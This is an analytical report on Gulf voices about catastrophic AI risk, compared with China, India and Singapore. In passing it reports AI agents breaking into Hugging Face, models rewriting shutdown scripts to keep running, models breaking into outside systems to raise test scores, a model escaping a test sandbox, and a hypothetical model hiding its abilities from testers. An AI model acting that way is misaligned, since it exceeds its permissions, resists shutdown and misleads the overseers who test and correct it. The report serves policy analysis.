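A few people in the Gulf discuss catastrophic AI risk year after year. The easiest to find are people who work in the UAE and speak mostly in English. Mo Gawdat, an Egyptian author and former Google executive, is the most famous. AI Safety UAE, a group of professionals, meets monthly in Dubai. Students at New York University's Abu Dhabi campus made the most direct statement about the UAE's own plans, several years before the warnings of September 2026. The most prominent sceptic is Eric Xing, who runs Abu Dhabi's AI university.

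| | Based in | Source of income | View of the danger | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mo Gawdat | Dubai | Books, talks, start-ups | A dark decade or more, caused by human values | People everywhere |
| AI Safety UAE | Dubai | Unclear; some courses are free | Ranges from child safety to humanity's long-term future | Professionals |
| Students at NYU Abu Dhabi | Abu Dhabi | None stated; a student project | Badly aligned AI could hurt the UAE in particular | Students and engineers |
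| Eric Xing | Abu Dhabi | A state-funded university | Extinction is science fiction, but opaque models could cause a disaster | Newspaper readers and policymakers |

There are probably others, who could include researchers at Gulf universities, people who translate safety material into Arabic, and residents who signed the open letters of 2023 and 2025 but said nothing else in public.

### Mo Gawdat

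Gawdat spent 27 years at IBM, NCR, Microsoft and Google, and later led business strategy at Google X, the company's laboratory for projects such as self-driving cars, according to WISE's *Mo Gawdat*, a speaker profile from a Qatari education forum. The evidence that he lives in Dubai is weak, coming from a copy of his LinkedIn profile hosted by Icebreaker Labs, which also describes him as self-employed. He doesn't appear to draw a salary from any Gulf government. He has commercial reasons to be dramatic, since he sells books about the future, and to be hopeful, since he is building an AI company.

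His view of the danger has changed. In 2021 the journalist Hugo Rifkind profiled him for The Times of London as a man who believed AI was an apocalyptic threat. Rifkind traced the belief to robot arms at Google that were learning to pick up children's toys.

By 2025 Gawdat mostly blamed people. "There is absolutely nothing wrong with AI," he said. Gizmodo's *The World Will Enter a 15-Year AI Dystopia in 2027* summarizes the argument he made on a podcast. He argued that technology magnifies the abilities and values people already have. He thinks the strongest of those values today is capitalism, so companies use AI to raise profits, even when that means cutting jobs instead of making work easier. In his view, AI also gives more power to people who already have too much, and better tools to those who want to do harm. Gawdat expected this to cause a dystopia starting in 2027 and lasting 12 to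 15 years, with something much better possible afterwards.

He therefore wants the public to press governments to regulate how people use AI, not AI itself. He argued that nobody can design a hammer that drives nails but can't kill, so the law punishes whoever kills with one.

The hammer comparison works well for fraud or surveillance, where a person misuses the tool, but badly for loss of control. No user told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a law about use would hardly have applied, whereas a rule about design or testing might have prevented the break-in. Gawdat has therefore set aside loss of control, the risk that best supports slowing AI down, although he still sounds more alarmed than almost anyone else in the region.

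Mo Gawdat was gentler in Doha in November 2025, at least in a local newspaper's account. The Peninsula's *Mo Gawdat Explores Writing, AI, and the Human Connection* (2025) covers his talk at Qatar National Library, part of a series run by the Qatar Foundation. He told the audience that everyone had "the right to be afraid" and that "we have cracked intelligence", and said they could either sit in fear or get on top of the wave. Most of the article is about his late son, his decision to write a book with an AI as co-author, and a start-up whose code he and his co-founder had written in six weeks. It doesn't mention a dystopia or any need to put pressure on governments. He may have said more than the newspaper printed, but the advice it reported was about people's state of mind and included no request to Qatar's government, which launched its own AI company a month later.

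In September 2026 Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, predicted that the world would be unrecognisable by the end of 2027, according to *Mo Gawdat*, an article on a Greek technology site (Vlachakis, 2026). He expected an "explosion" of AI agents within a year, especially agents that can work on long tasks. The Gulf columnists who wrote about extinction that autumn responded to Dario Amodei, Rumman Chowdhury and Elon Musk, although Gawdat was much nearer to them and had made forecasts of his own.

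### Eric Xing and the flying bicycle

Xing made the fullest argument against extinction warnings of anyone working in the Gulf. He was a longtime professor at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States before moving to Abu Dhabi in 2020 to lead MBZUAI (Fortune, 2025). In *Ignore the doomerists*, published in The National on 10 November 2023, Xing (2023) begins with nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, which he considers real dangers, and puts the threat from AI "firmly in the realm of science fiction".

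His first reason is that people who predict catastrophe assume that a few years of rapid growth will continue indefinitely. He compares them to someone who watches a cyclist speed up and concludes that the bicycle will eventually fly. He writes that physical laws and energy supplies limit every technology, and that there was no evidence that existing methods would, without a major new idea, lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work.

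Xing then argues that a chatbot with encyclopaedic knowledge would have to become AGI, then a superintelligence, and then an enemy able to wipe out humanity. He thinks each leap needs breakthroughs that are "likely impossible".

Splitting the story into steps is useful because the whole chain is less likely than any one step, but the result depends heavily on the probabilities chosen. If each of the three leaps had an even chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be one in eight, which is higher than Evan Hubinger's estimate of a little over 10%. If each had a one-in-ten chance, it would be one in a thousand. Xing gives no numbers, and the first leap looks much less remote now than in 2023. He also makes the chain less likely than it needs to be by including emotions and consciousness in his account of superintelligence. The failures that worry safety researchers require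 only a capable system with a slightly wrong goal.

Xing also blames the Chernobyl accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on bad management, not technology, and argues that AI, being mostly digital, gives people many opportunities to check what it does. That was a fair description of chatbots in 2023, but it fits agents less well because their purpose is to remove some of those checks. The two disasters also partly support the case for worrying about AI, since managers as fallible as those at Chernobyl will be supervising it.

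He also writes that the rules governments were discussing were really meant to "undermine the open-source AI community" and protect the profits of large companies. Many developers of open models in other countries made the same complaint. The argument also suits Abu Dhabi, where the Technology Innovation Institute gives away its Falcon models.

The essay appeared eight days after the end of the AI summit at Bletchley Park, where the UAE had signed a declaration about "catastrophic" harm. Xing cited Bletchley as an example of AI sceptics panicking the public and governments. The head of a state-funded university was disparaging the thinking behind a text his own government had just signed, in a newspaper whose owner is controlled by a vice-president of the country. This doesn't seem to have harmed him. Two days later he published another version, Xing (2023), in *The RenAIssance*, with the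 World Economic Forum, and MBZUAI put it on its own website. People in the UAE can evidently contradict an official position on AI, at least when they are arguing for building more of it.

Yet Xing worries about a different kind of catastrophe. MBZUAI's *The head of Abu Dhabi's AI university*, whose headline says he wants to defuse a technological "atomic bomb", describes his worry that researchers keep making models bigger before they understand the smaller ones. He imagines an AI system at a power plant causing an industrial accident by making crazy recommendations without anyone realising. This resembles the invented case of the agent in charge of a city's desalination plants. Xing and the people he calls doomerists therefore agree that nobody understands these systems well enough to trust them with a power plant, but they disagree about whether a system could defeat every attempt to correct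 it.

Xing's essay criticises two events in England, the Bletchley summit and a debate at the Oxford Union, rather than replying to Gawdat. In local argument about extinction, each side has generally answered somebody abroad. In January 2025 Anil Bhoyrul, the editor of Entrepreneur Middle East, also took up the warnings of AI's "godfather", but more lightly. Bhoyrul (2025), in *Editor's Note*, opens with jokes about Al Pacino and concludes in the standfirst that AI saves a great deal of money but that "humans are needed more than ever". That is a sensible thing to tell business readers worried about jobs, but it doesn't address the risk of extinction.

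### Students in Abu Dhabi

Students came closest to a domestic challenge. The student group EA NYU Abu Dhabi is part of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and in which many people work on extinction risks. The group wrote a careers guide, *Technical AI Safety in the United Arab Emirates*, in about 2022.

The students argued that the UAE's goal of leading the world in AI might make it "uniquely susceptible to harm by an unaligned AI". The country already used AI in everyday life and planned to use much more, so the government would probably be eager to deploy AGI once someone built it. If the system's goals did not match human values, the side effects could harm the country's people and economy. In this argument, the danger comes partly from the national strategy itself, a connection not found in any of the 17 newspaper items from the autumn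 of 2026.

They made their case very politely. They quoted the official Dubai toolkit, which says that AGI and superintelligence should serve all of humanity if anyone develops them, and suggested that the government might therefore support alignment research. They didn't name G42 or any other company, and they didn't ask the government to slow down. They published the piece in English on an effective altruism website, so few Emirati officials are likely to have read it.

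At the time, the students could not identify anyone in the UAE working on technical AI safety, though they mentioned one laboratory at MBZUAI whose research was related. They mainly advised people who cared about the problem to leave. Most jobs required a doctorate, preferably from a leading foreign university, and most of the employers were in Western countries. They also discussed returning to found a safety laboratory in the region but warned that money, colleagues and staff would be hard to find.

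Their search is several years old, and the guide can't show how many safety researchers the UAE has now.

### Monthly meetings in Dubai

AI Safety UAE has since provided at least part of what the students missed. It describes itself as a community for people who work on AI safety or are seriously committed to it, and it meets at Coders HQ in Dubai's Emirates Towers. The machine-learning engineer Naiyarah Hussain was leading the local AI safety community in June 2025, according to the announcement for an event called *Applied AI Safety*, which listed her as a speaker. The other speakers included a professor of cyber ethics and an independent researcher in data ethics.

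| Event | Subject | People |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Talks | AI risks, governance and global standards | 167 attended |
| Scaling AI Agents Safely, July 2026 | AI agents in government | 153 registered |
| Compute governance meetup, May 2026 | Monitoring the computing power used for AI | 31 registered |
| The Future of AI | An introductory course | 25 attended |
| Literacy Working Group | An eight-week course on risk and alignment | 10 at most |

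The group does discuss catastrophic risk, mainly in its courses. AI Safety UAE's *The Future of AI* is advertised as covering "the long-term future of humanity", and the organisers offered a waiting list for it. Much of the teaching material comes from Europe. *The Future of AI* follows a programme by BlueDot Impact, a British organisation that trains people for careers in AI safety. BlueDot Impact also presented the largest event in the table, *AI Safety Talks*. The longer course, *Literacy Working Group*, uses a textbook from the French Center for AI Safety. A Dubai resident can study loss of control for free and in person, in a local class of ten.

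Other meetings stay close to official themes. The UAE declared 2026 the Year of the Family, and in January of that year, AI Safety UAE held a session for parents on protecting children who use AI.

The July 2026 event brought the group closest to the government's own programme. The UAE wants AI agents to run 50% of federal services, and the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence's *Scaling AI Agents Safely* announced a joint session on how to introduce such agents "safely, reliably, and at government scale". In both this announcement and AI Safety UAE's *Scaling AI Agents Safely*, the organisers took the target as given and asked how to meet it. The Hugging Face break-in happened the same month, and a critic would have asked whether 50% was a wise target and who could switch the agents off.

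That may well be the more effective approach. An engineer who persuades a ministry to limit what its AI agents can do without approval achieves more than a columnist whom no official reads. But the public doesn't hear the argument, and AI Safety UAE doesn't seem to be trying to reach the public. It asks for members who can contribute to the field and promises "high-trust conversations". The questions listed for its May session on computing power were general ones about gaps in monitoring, although one of the world's largest AI campuses was under construction in the next emirate. Participants may have discussed the campus during the session.

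### Safety research and public warning

Technical safety research, which aims to make AI systems do what their operators intend, is different from publicly warning that the operators may fail. A government can easily fund the research because agents that don't misbehave are useful to it and expertise brings prestige. Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Participates in Drafting the International AI Safety Report 2026* presents the kingdom's part in the report as a contribution to Vision 2030, the national development plan. At AI Safety UAE's *AI Safety Technical Showcase* in April 2026, students likewise spoke alongside professionals and start-ups to present projects rather than to warn the public.

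Universities can offer the same kind of protection. King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), near Jeddah, lists on its *Safety* page an intern from Beirut who works on alignment and AI safety. His listing shows that a person can do this work openly in Saudi Arabia, though one intern is not a measure of the university's research. Xing could fund a whole department to study what happens inside large models, which his own worries seem to justify, and still call talk of extinction absurd.

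However, the two activities can be hard to separate. Hubinger was doing safety research at Anthropic when he estimated the chance of extinction. If a researcher in Abu Dhabi found that a state laboratory's model was hiding its abilities during tests, the finding would be technical research until she told a journalist, at which point Emirati law on confidential data would become relevant.

Nobody named here is known to have faced legal or professional consequences for speaking about AI. Gawdat has been welcomed. Fast Company Middle East's *Mo Gawdat* celebrates his career, and Qatari institutions have hosted him. But he criticises capitalism and humanity in general, so his treatment is a poor guide to how someone who criticised Humain would be treated. The students' guide points to a less dramatic consequence, in that a young person in the UAE who took the danger seriously was advised to build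 a career in another country.

Nationality and language probably limit the influence of the people who stay. Gawdat is Egyptian and Xing came from an American university, while AI Safety UAE's announcements don't give its organisers' nationalities. All of them have made their case mainly in English, to readers abroad or to other professionals. The Saudi and Bahraini columnists who wrote about extinction in Arabic had a much larger local audience, but they took their facts from Americans. Engineers at Coders HQ could have explained to a Saudi columnist how an AI agent escapes a test, and a columnist could have helped them reach that audience.

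## Do countries with similar press controls or similar hopes for AI show the same silence?

China does not show the same silence. Its government controls the press at least as tightly as the Saudi government does, yet President Xi Jinping, the internet regulator and state-employed scientists have all publicly warned that people could lose control of AI. India and Singapore are harder to judge, because the Indian evidence is a count of English-language articles that ends in 2024 and the Singaporean evidence is a handful of stories about other countries.

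Each explanation of the Gulf's silence can be checked against China, Singapore and India. If press control is the cause, we would expect newspapers to avoid the subject in China and Singapore but not in India. If hope for growth is the cause, India should be quiet too, since its public is about as optimistic about AI as the Gulf's. If people stay quiet because other countries build the most powerful models, we would expect silence in India and Singapore but not in China, which has leading laboratories.

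India is an imperfect example of a free press. It has thousands of private newspapers and a vocal opposition, but Reporters Without Borders ranked it 151st in 2025, more than seventy places below Qatar.

### Official warnings in China

In September 2024, Chinese regulators published an AI safety framework that said future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with people for control, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. A year later, they added a sudden leap in intelligence to the scenario and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, took the new version as a sign of growing concern among China's technical experts and policy advisers.

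The third version came out on 14 September 2026 at a cybersecurity event in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). That was six days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, though drafting must have started long before. National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that people should watch whether it outruns human foresight and control. It also calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic AI risks.

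They also describe ways a model could fail, such as taking permissions and resources that nobody gave it, deceiving its testers, hiding its abilities or refusing instructions. A boxed passage cites reports of models that rewrote shutdown scripts to keep running, and of models that broke into real outside systems to improve a test score. The second example presumably refers to OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face.

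Saudi Arabia's framework of the same year lists "loss of human control" as a risk, but the lawyers' summaries of it contain nothing this specific. The Chinese committee also warns that users can strip the safeguards from an open model and that the developer can't then repair every copy. This applies to Abu Dhabi's Falcon models too.

Rebecca Arcesati, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *Forum*, says Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 contained his first known mention of losing control of AI in particular. She isn't sure he meant what safety researchers mean. "Controllability" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) notes that Chinese writing has no established definition of "loss of control" for AI.

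Some Chinese officials clearly have other dangers in mind. In September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named six principal risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). China Daily's account, *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), covers political rumours, cyberattacks and foreign spying, but not AI that escapes its operators' control.

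Scientists go further. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, and signed that year's pause letter and extinction statement. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns on the dangers of superintelligence, collects his remarks and similar ones in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), though it had reason to choose the most encouraging quotations. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng argues that even small errors in a superintelligence's goals could be catastrophic, and that it would be better to slow down. His interviewer was a commentator for People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper.

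Zeng works for a state academy, so depending on a government salary doesn't by itself stop an expert from warning of extinction. The shortage of such warnings in the Gulf must have some further cause, which may simply be that the region has far fewer senior AI scientists.

### Chinese critics look abroad

Chinese media relayed the warnings of September 2026 about as fast as the Gulf press did. The state-run site Guangming Online had a Global Times report on the Anthropic researchers up by 10 September (translated in Cowhig 2026). Emarat Al Youm ran its story in Dubai the same day.

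The tone hardened after Dario Amodei published his letter in favour of slowing down. Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Global Times had some grounds for this. Its *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) counted twelve mentions of China and quoted Amodei's belief that his measures would slow Chinese progress and widen America's lead. Amodei was not targeting Saudi Arabia, so Firas Trabulsi, writing in Okaz, could treat him as a credible witness.

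Chinese engineers were often just as hostile. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the AI company DeepSeek, that went viral that month. Liu felt he had no choice but to join a "cruel arms race" and expected AI to match his own work within a year. He broke off a passage about communism because he feared the censors, but the post stayed online and a state-owned business outlet covered it sympathetically. The post comes closer to a domestic challenge than anything in the Gulf sample of 17 articles. Yet Liu defended his employer because he thought cheap, open models from DeepSeek were the best protection against a future in which Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI.

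In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got round the restrictions of a test environment belonging to Britain's AI Security Institute. The Reuters story and *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), a column published in South Korea, both mention the incident. It gave Chinese newspapers an obvious reason to press Moonshot for an explanation, but it is unclear whether any in Beijing or Shanghai did. China Media Project, which studies the country's media, describes China's AI future as a promise from on high, "not a conversation boiling up from below". It doesn't expect a local backlash against data centres in China like the one that has spread in the United States, Britain and Germany.

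Press control in China therefore seems to affect whom writers blame more than which dangers they discuss. Regulators had been writing about loss of control for more than a year when China Daily printed Zeng's interview, so the state newspaper took little risk. If Gulf newspapers also follow their governments, they have had much less official discussion of these dangers to follow, because officials such as Omar Al Olama say that people exaggerate what these systems can do. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Gulf columnists went well beyond the official line in September.

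### Nearer the frontier, more alarmed?

The Chinese government may have spoken up because its companies were catching up. Xiaomeng Lu, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, thinks that leaders treated the safety of large models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, and took it more seriously as the models approached the frontier. Thorbecke quotes Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, as saying similarly that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks". Many people in China still find the doomsday warnings remote and Western, according to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026).

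China's progress toward the AI frontier can explain at most part of why its officials warn about AI, because they began when Chinese models were still well behind OpenAI's. In July 2023, China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press the stop button. Later progress may have led officials to give such warnings more often, and more senior officials to give them.

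### Newspapers in six countries

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared English-language coverage of AI's harms in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It used much the same method and period (January 2022 to October 2024) as the 27-country study that Allaham and colleagues published earlier that year. Paywalls and dead links blocked more than four-fifths of the articles the researchers wanted, leaving 31,252. GPT-4o identified 12,385 of these as describing a harm and sorted the harms into the seven categories of the MIT risk catalogue, which the Saudi risk framework closely matches. On 300 harms that the researchers had sorted by hand, the model's average F1 score was 0.90.

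They gave no separate figure for existential risk in the new study. The closest category is "AI system safety, failures and limitations".

| Country | Outlets | Articles reporting harm | Share on AI safety, failures and limitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 4 | 266 | 21.4% |
| United States | 69 | 7,983 | 20.1% |
| Britain | 18 | 2,114 | 18.9% |
| South Africa | 3 | 206 | 18.4% |
| India | 4 | 1,255 | 14.8% |
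| Australia | 7 | 561 | 14.4% |

The category includes both AI that pursues its own goals and software that is merely unreliable or hard to explain. In the American sample, articles in this category tended to be about extinction and loss of control in right-leaning outlets, and about chatbots with weak safeguards in left-leaning ones. Two newspapers could therefore have the same share of coverage in the category even if only one ever mentioned catastrophe.

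Hope for growth doesn't consistently predict a country's share. India's is clearly lower than America's, as one would expect if such hope kept the subject out of the news, but Australia's is just as low, and Australians were among the wariest people in the Melbourne team's 47-country survey. Distance from frontier AI doesn't predict the shares either. South Africa, which has no leading laboratory, is level with Britain, the home of Google DeepMind. The Israeli and South African samples are so small that chance could move their figures by about five points either way.

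These shares don't measure silence, in the Gulf or anywhere else, because they are calculated only from articles that already report harm. Suppose two newspapers each publish 1,000 articles on AI. The first reports harm in 100 of them, including 20 on AI safety, a share of 20%. The second reports harm in 400, including 60 on AI safety, a share of 15%. The second newspaper has published three times as many of these AI safety articles but has the lower share.

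The study also includes no Gulf outlets, and none of its six countries controls the press as the Gulf states do. It confirms that AI safety was a minority subject even where journalists can freely criticise AI companies. Allaham and colleagues didn't count articles that questioned a government's own AI programme, the kind of criticism that is rarest in the Gulf.

### India and Singapore

Three-quarters of the Indian articles came from The Times of India and NDTV. The sample contains nothing in Hindi, Tamil or any other Indian language, and nothing from the autumn of 2026, so it can't show how Indian columnists responded to Coxon. But India's government hosted the summit whose declaration left out AI's dangers, which suggests that an elected government with high hopes for AI can be as reluctant as a Gulf monarchy to discuss them.

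Singapore resembles the Gulf more closely. It is small and rich, with high hopes for AI but no leading laboratory. Its state investment company, Temasek, owns the broadcaster that runs CNA, much as Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund ultimately controls SRMG. Yet Singapore belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, which no Gulf state has joined. In 2025 it also hosted a conference where researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere drew up shared priorities for safety research. So a rich state with a managed press can evidently take up AI safety if it wants to.

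Singapore's media carried the warnings too. The Straits Times ran the Reuters story on China's preparations and an opinion column by Thorbecke, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). CNA also covered the preparations in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). These items look rather like the Gulf sample, with foreign alarm, a columnist who also writes for readers elsewhere, and nothing about the country's own AI programme. But articles about China are unlikely to contain criticism of Singapore. Allaham and colleagues collected 123 CNA articles on AI's harms but counted the broadcaster as American, so there is no separate figure for Singapore.

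### Predictions and findings

| Explanation | Prediction | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press control | China and Singapore avoid the subject, India doesn't | China discusses it but mostly blames America; Singapore relays foreign warnings | Fails for the subject as a whole, survives for domestic challenge |
| Hope for growth | All three avoid it | China doesn't; India's share is low, but so is wary Australia's | Fails alone |
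| Distance from frontier AI | India and Singapore avoid it, China doesn't | China fits in part; Singapore's government works on AI safety | Fails alone, may add to other causes |

Press control may still explain why people in the Gulf rarely challenge their own countries' AI projects, but the evidence is thin: Chinese critics mostly direct their anger at American companies. India would be the natural contrast, but nobody has counted how often its newspapers question Indian AI projects.

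Three countries are also too few to separate the causes. All three have high hopes for AI, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of those hopes. Singapore shares all three supposed causes with the Gulf, yet its government behaves differently, so something else must matter. Perhaps it is the standing of Singapore's scientists, or the government's wish to be useful to both Washington and Beijing. None of the three countries depends on oil revenue, so they can't test rentier-state theory. Norway, which has oil wealth and a free press, would be a better test.

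A fairly small study could settle more than this comparison does. Researchers could count the articles in The Straits Times and The Times of India since September 2026 in which writers ask who can switch off their own government's AI agents. If the Indian newspaper had printed several and the Singaporean one none, press control would become a much stronger explanation for the lack of domestic challenge in the Gulf.
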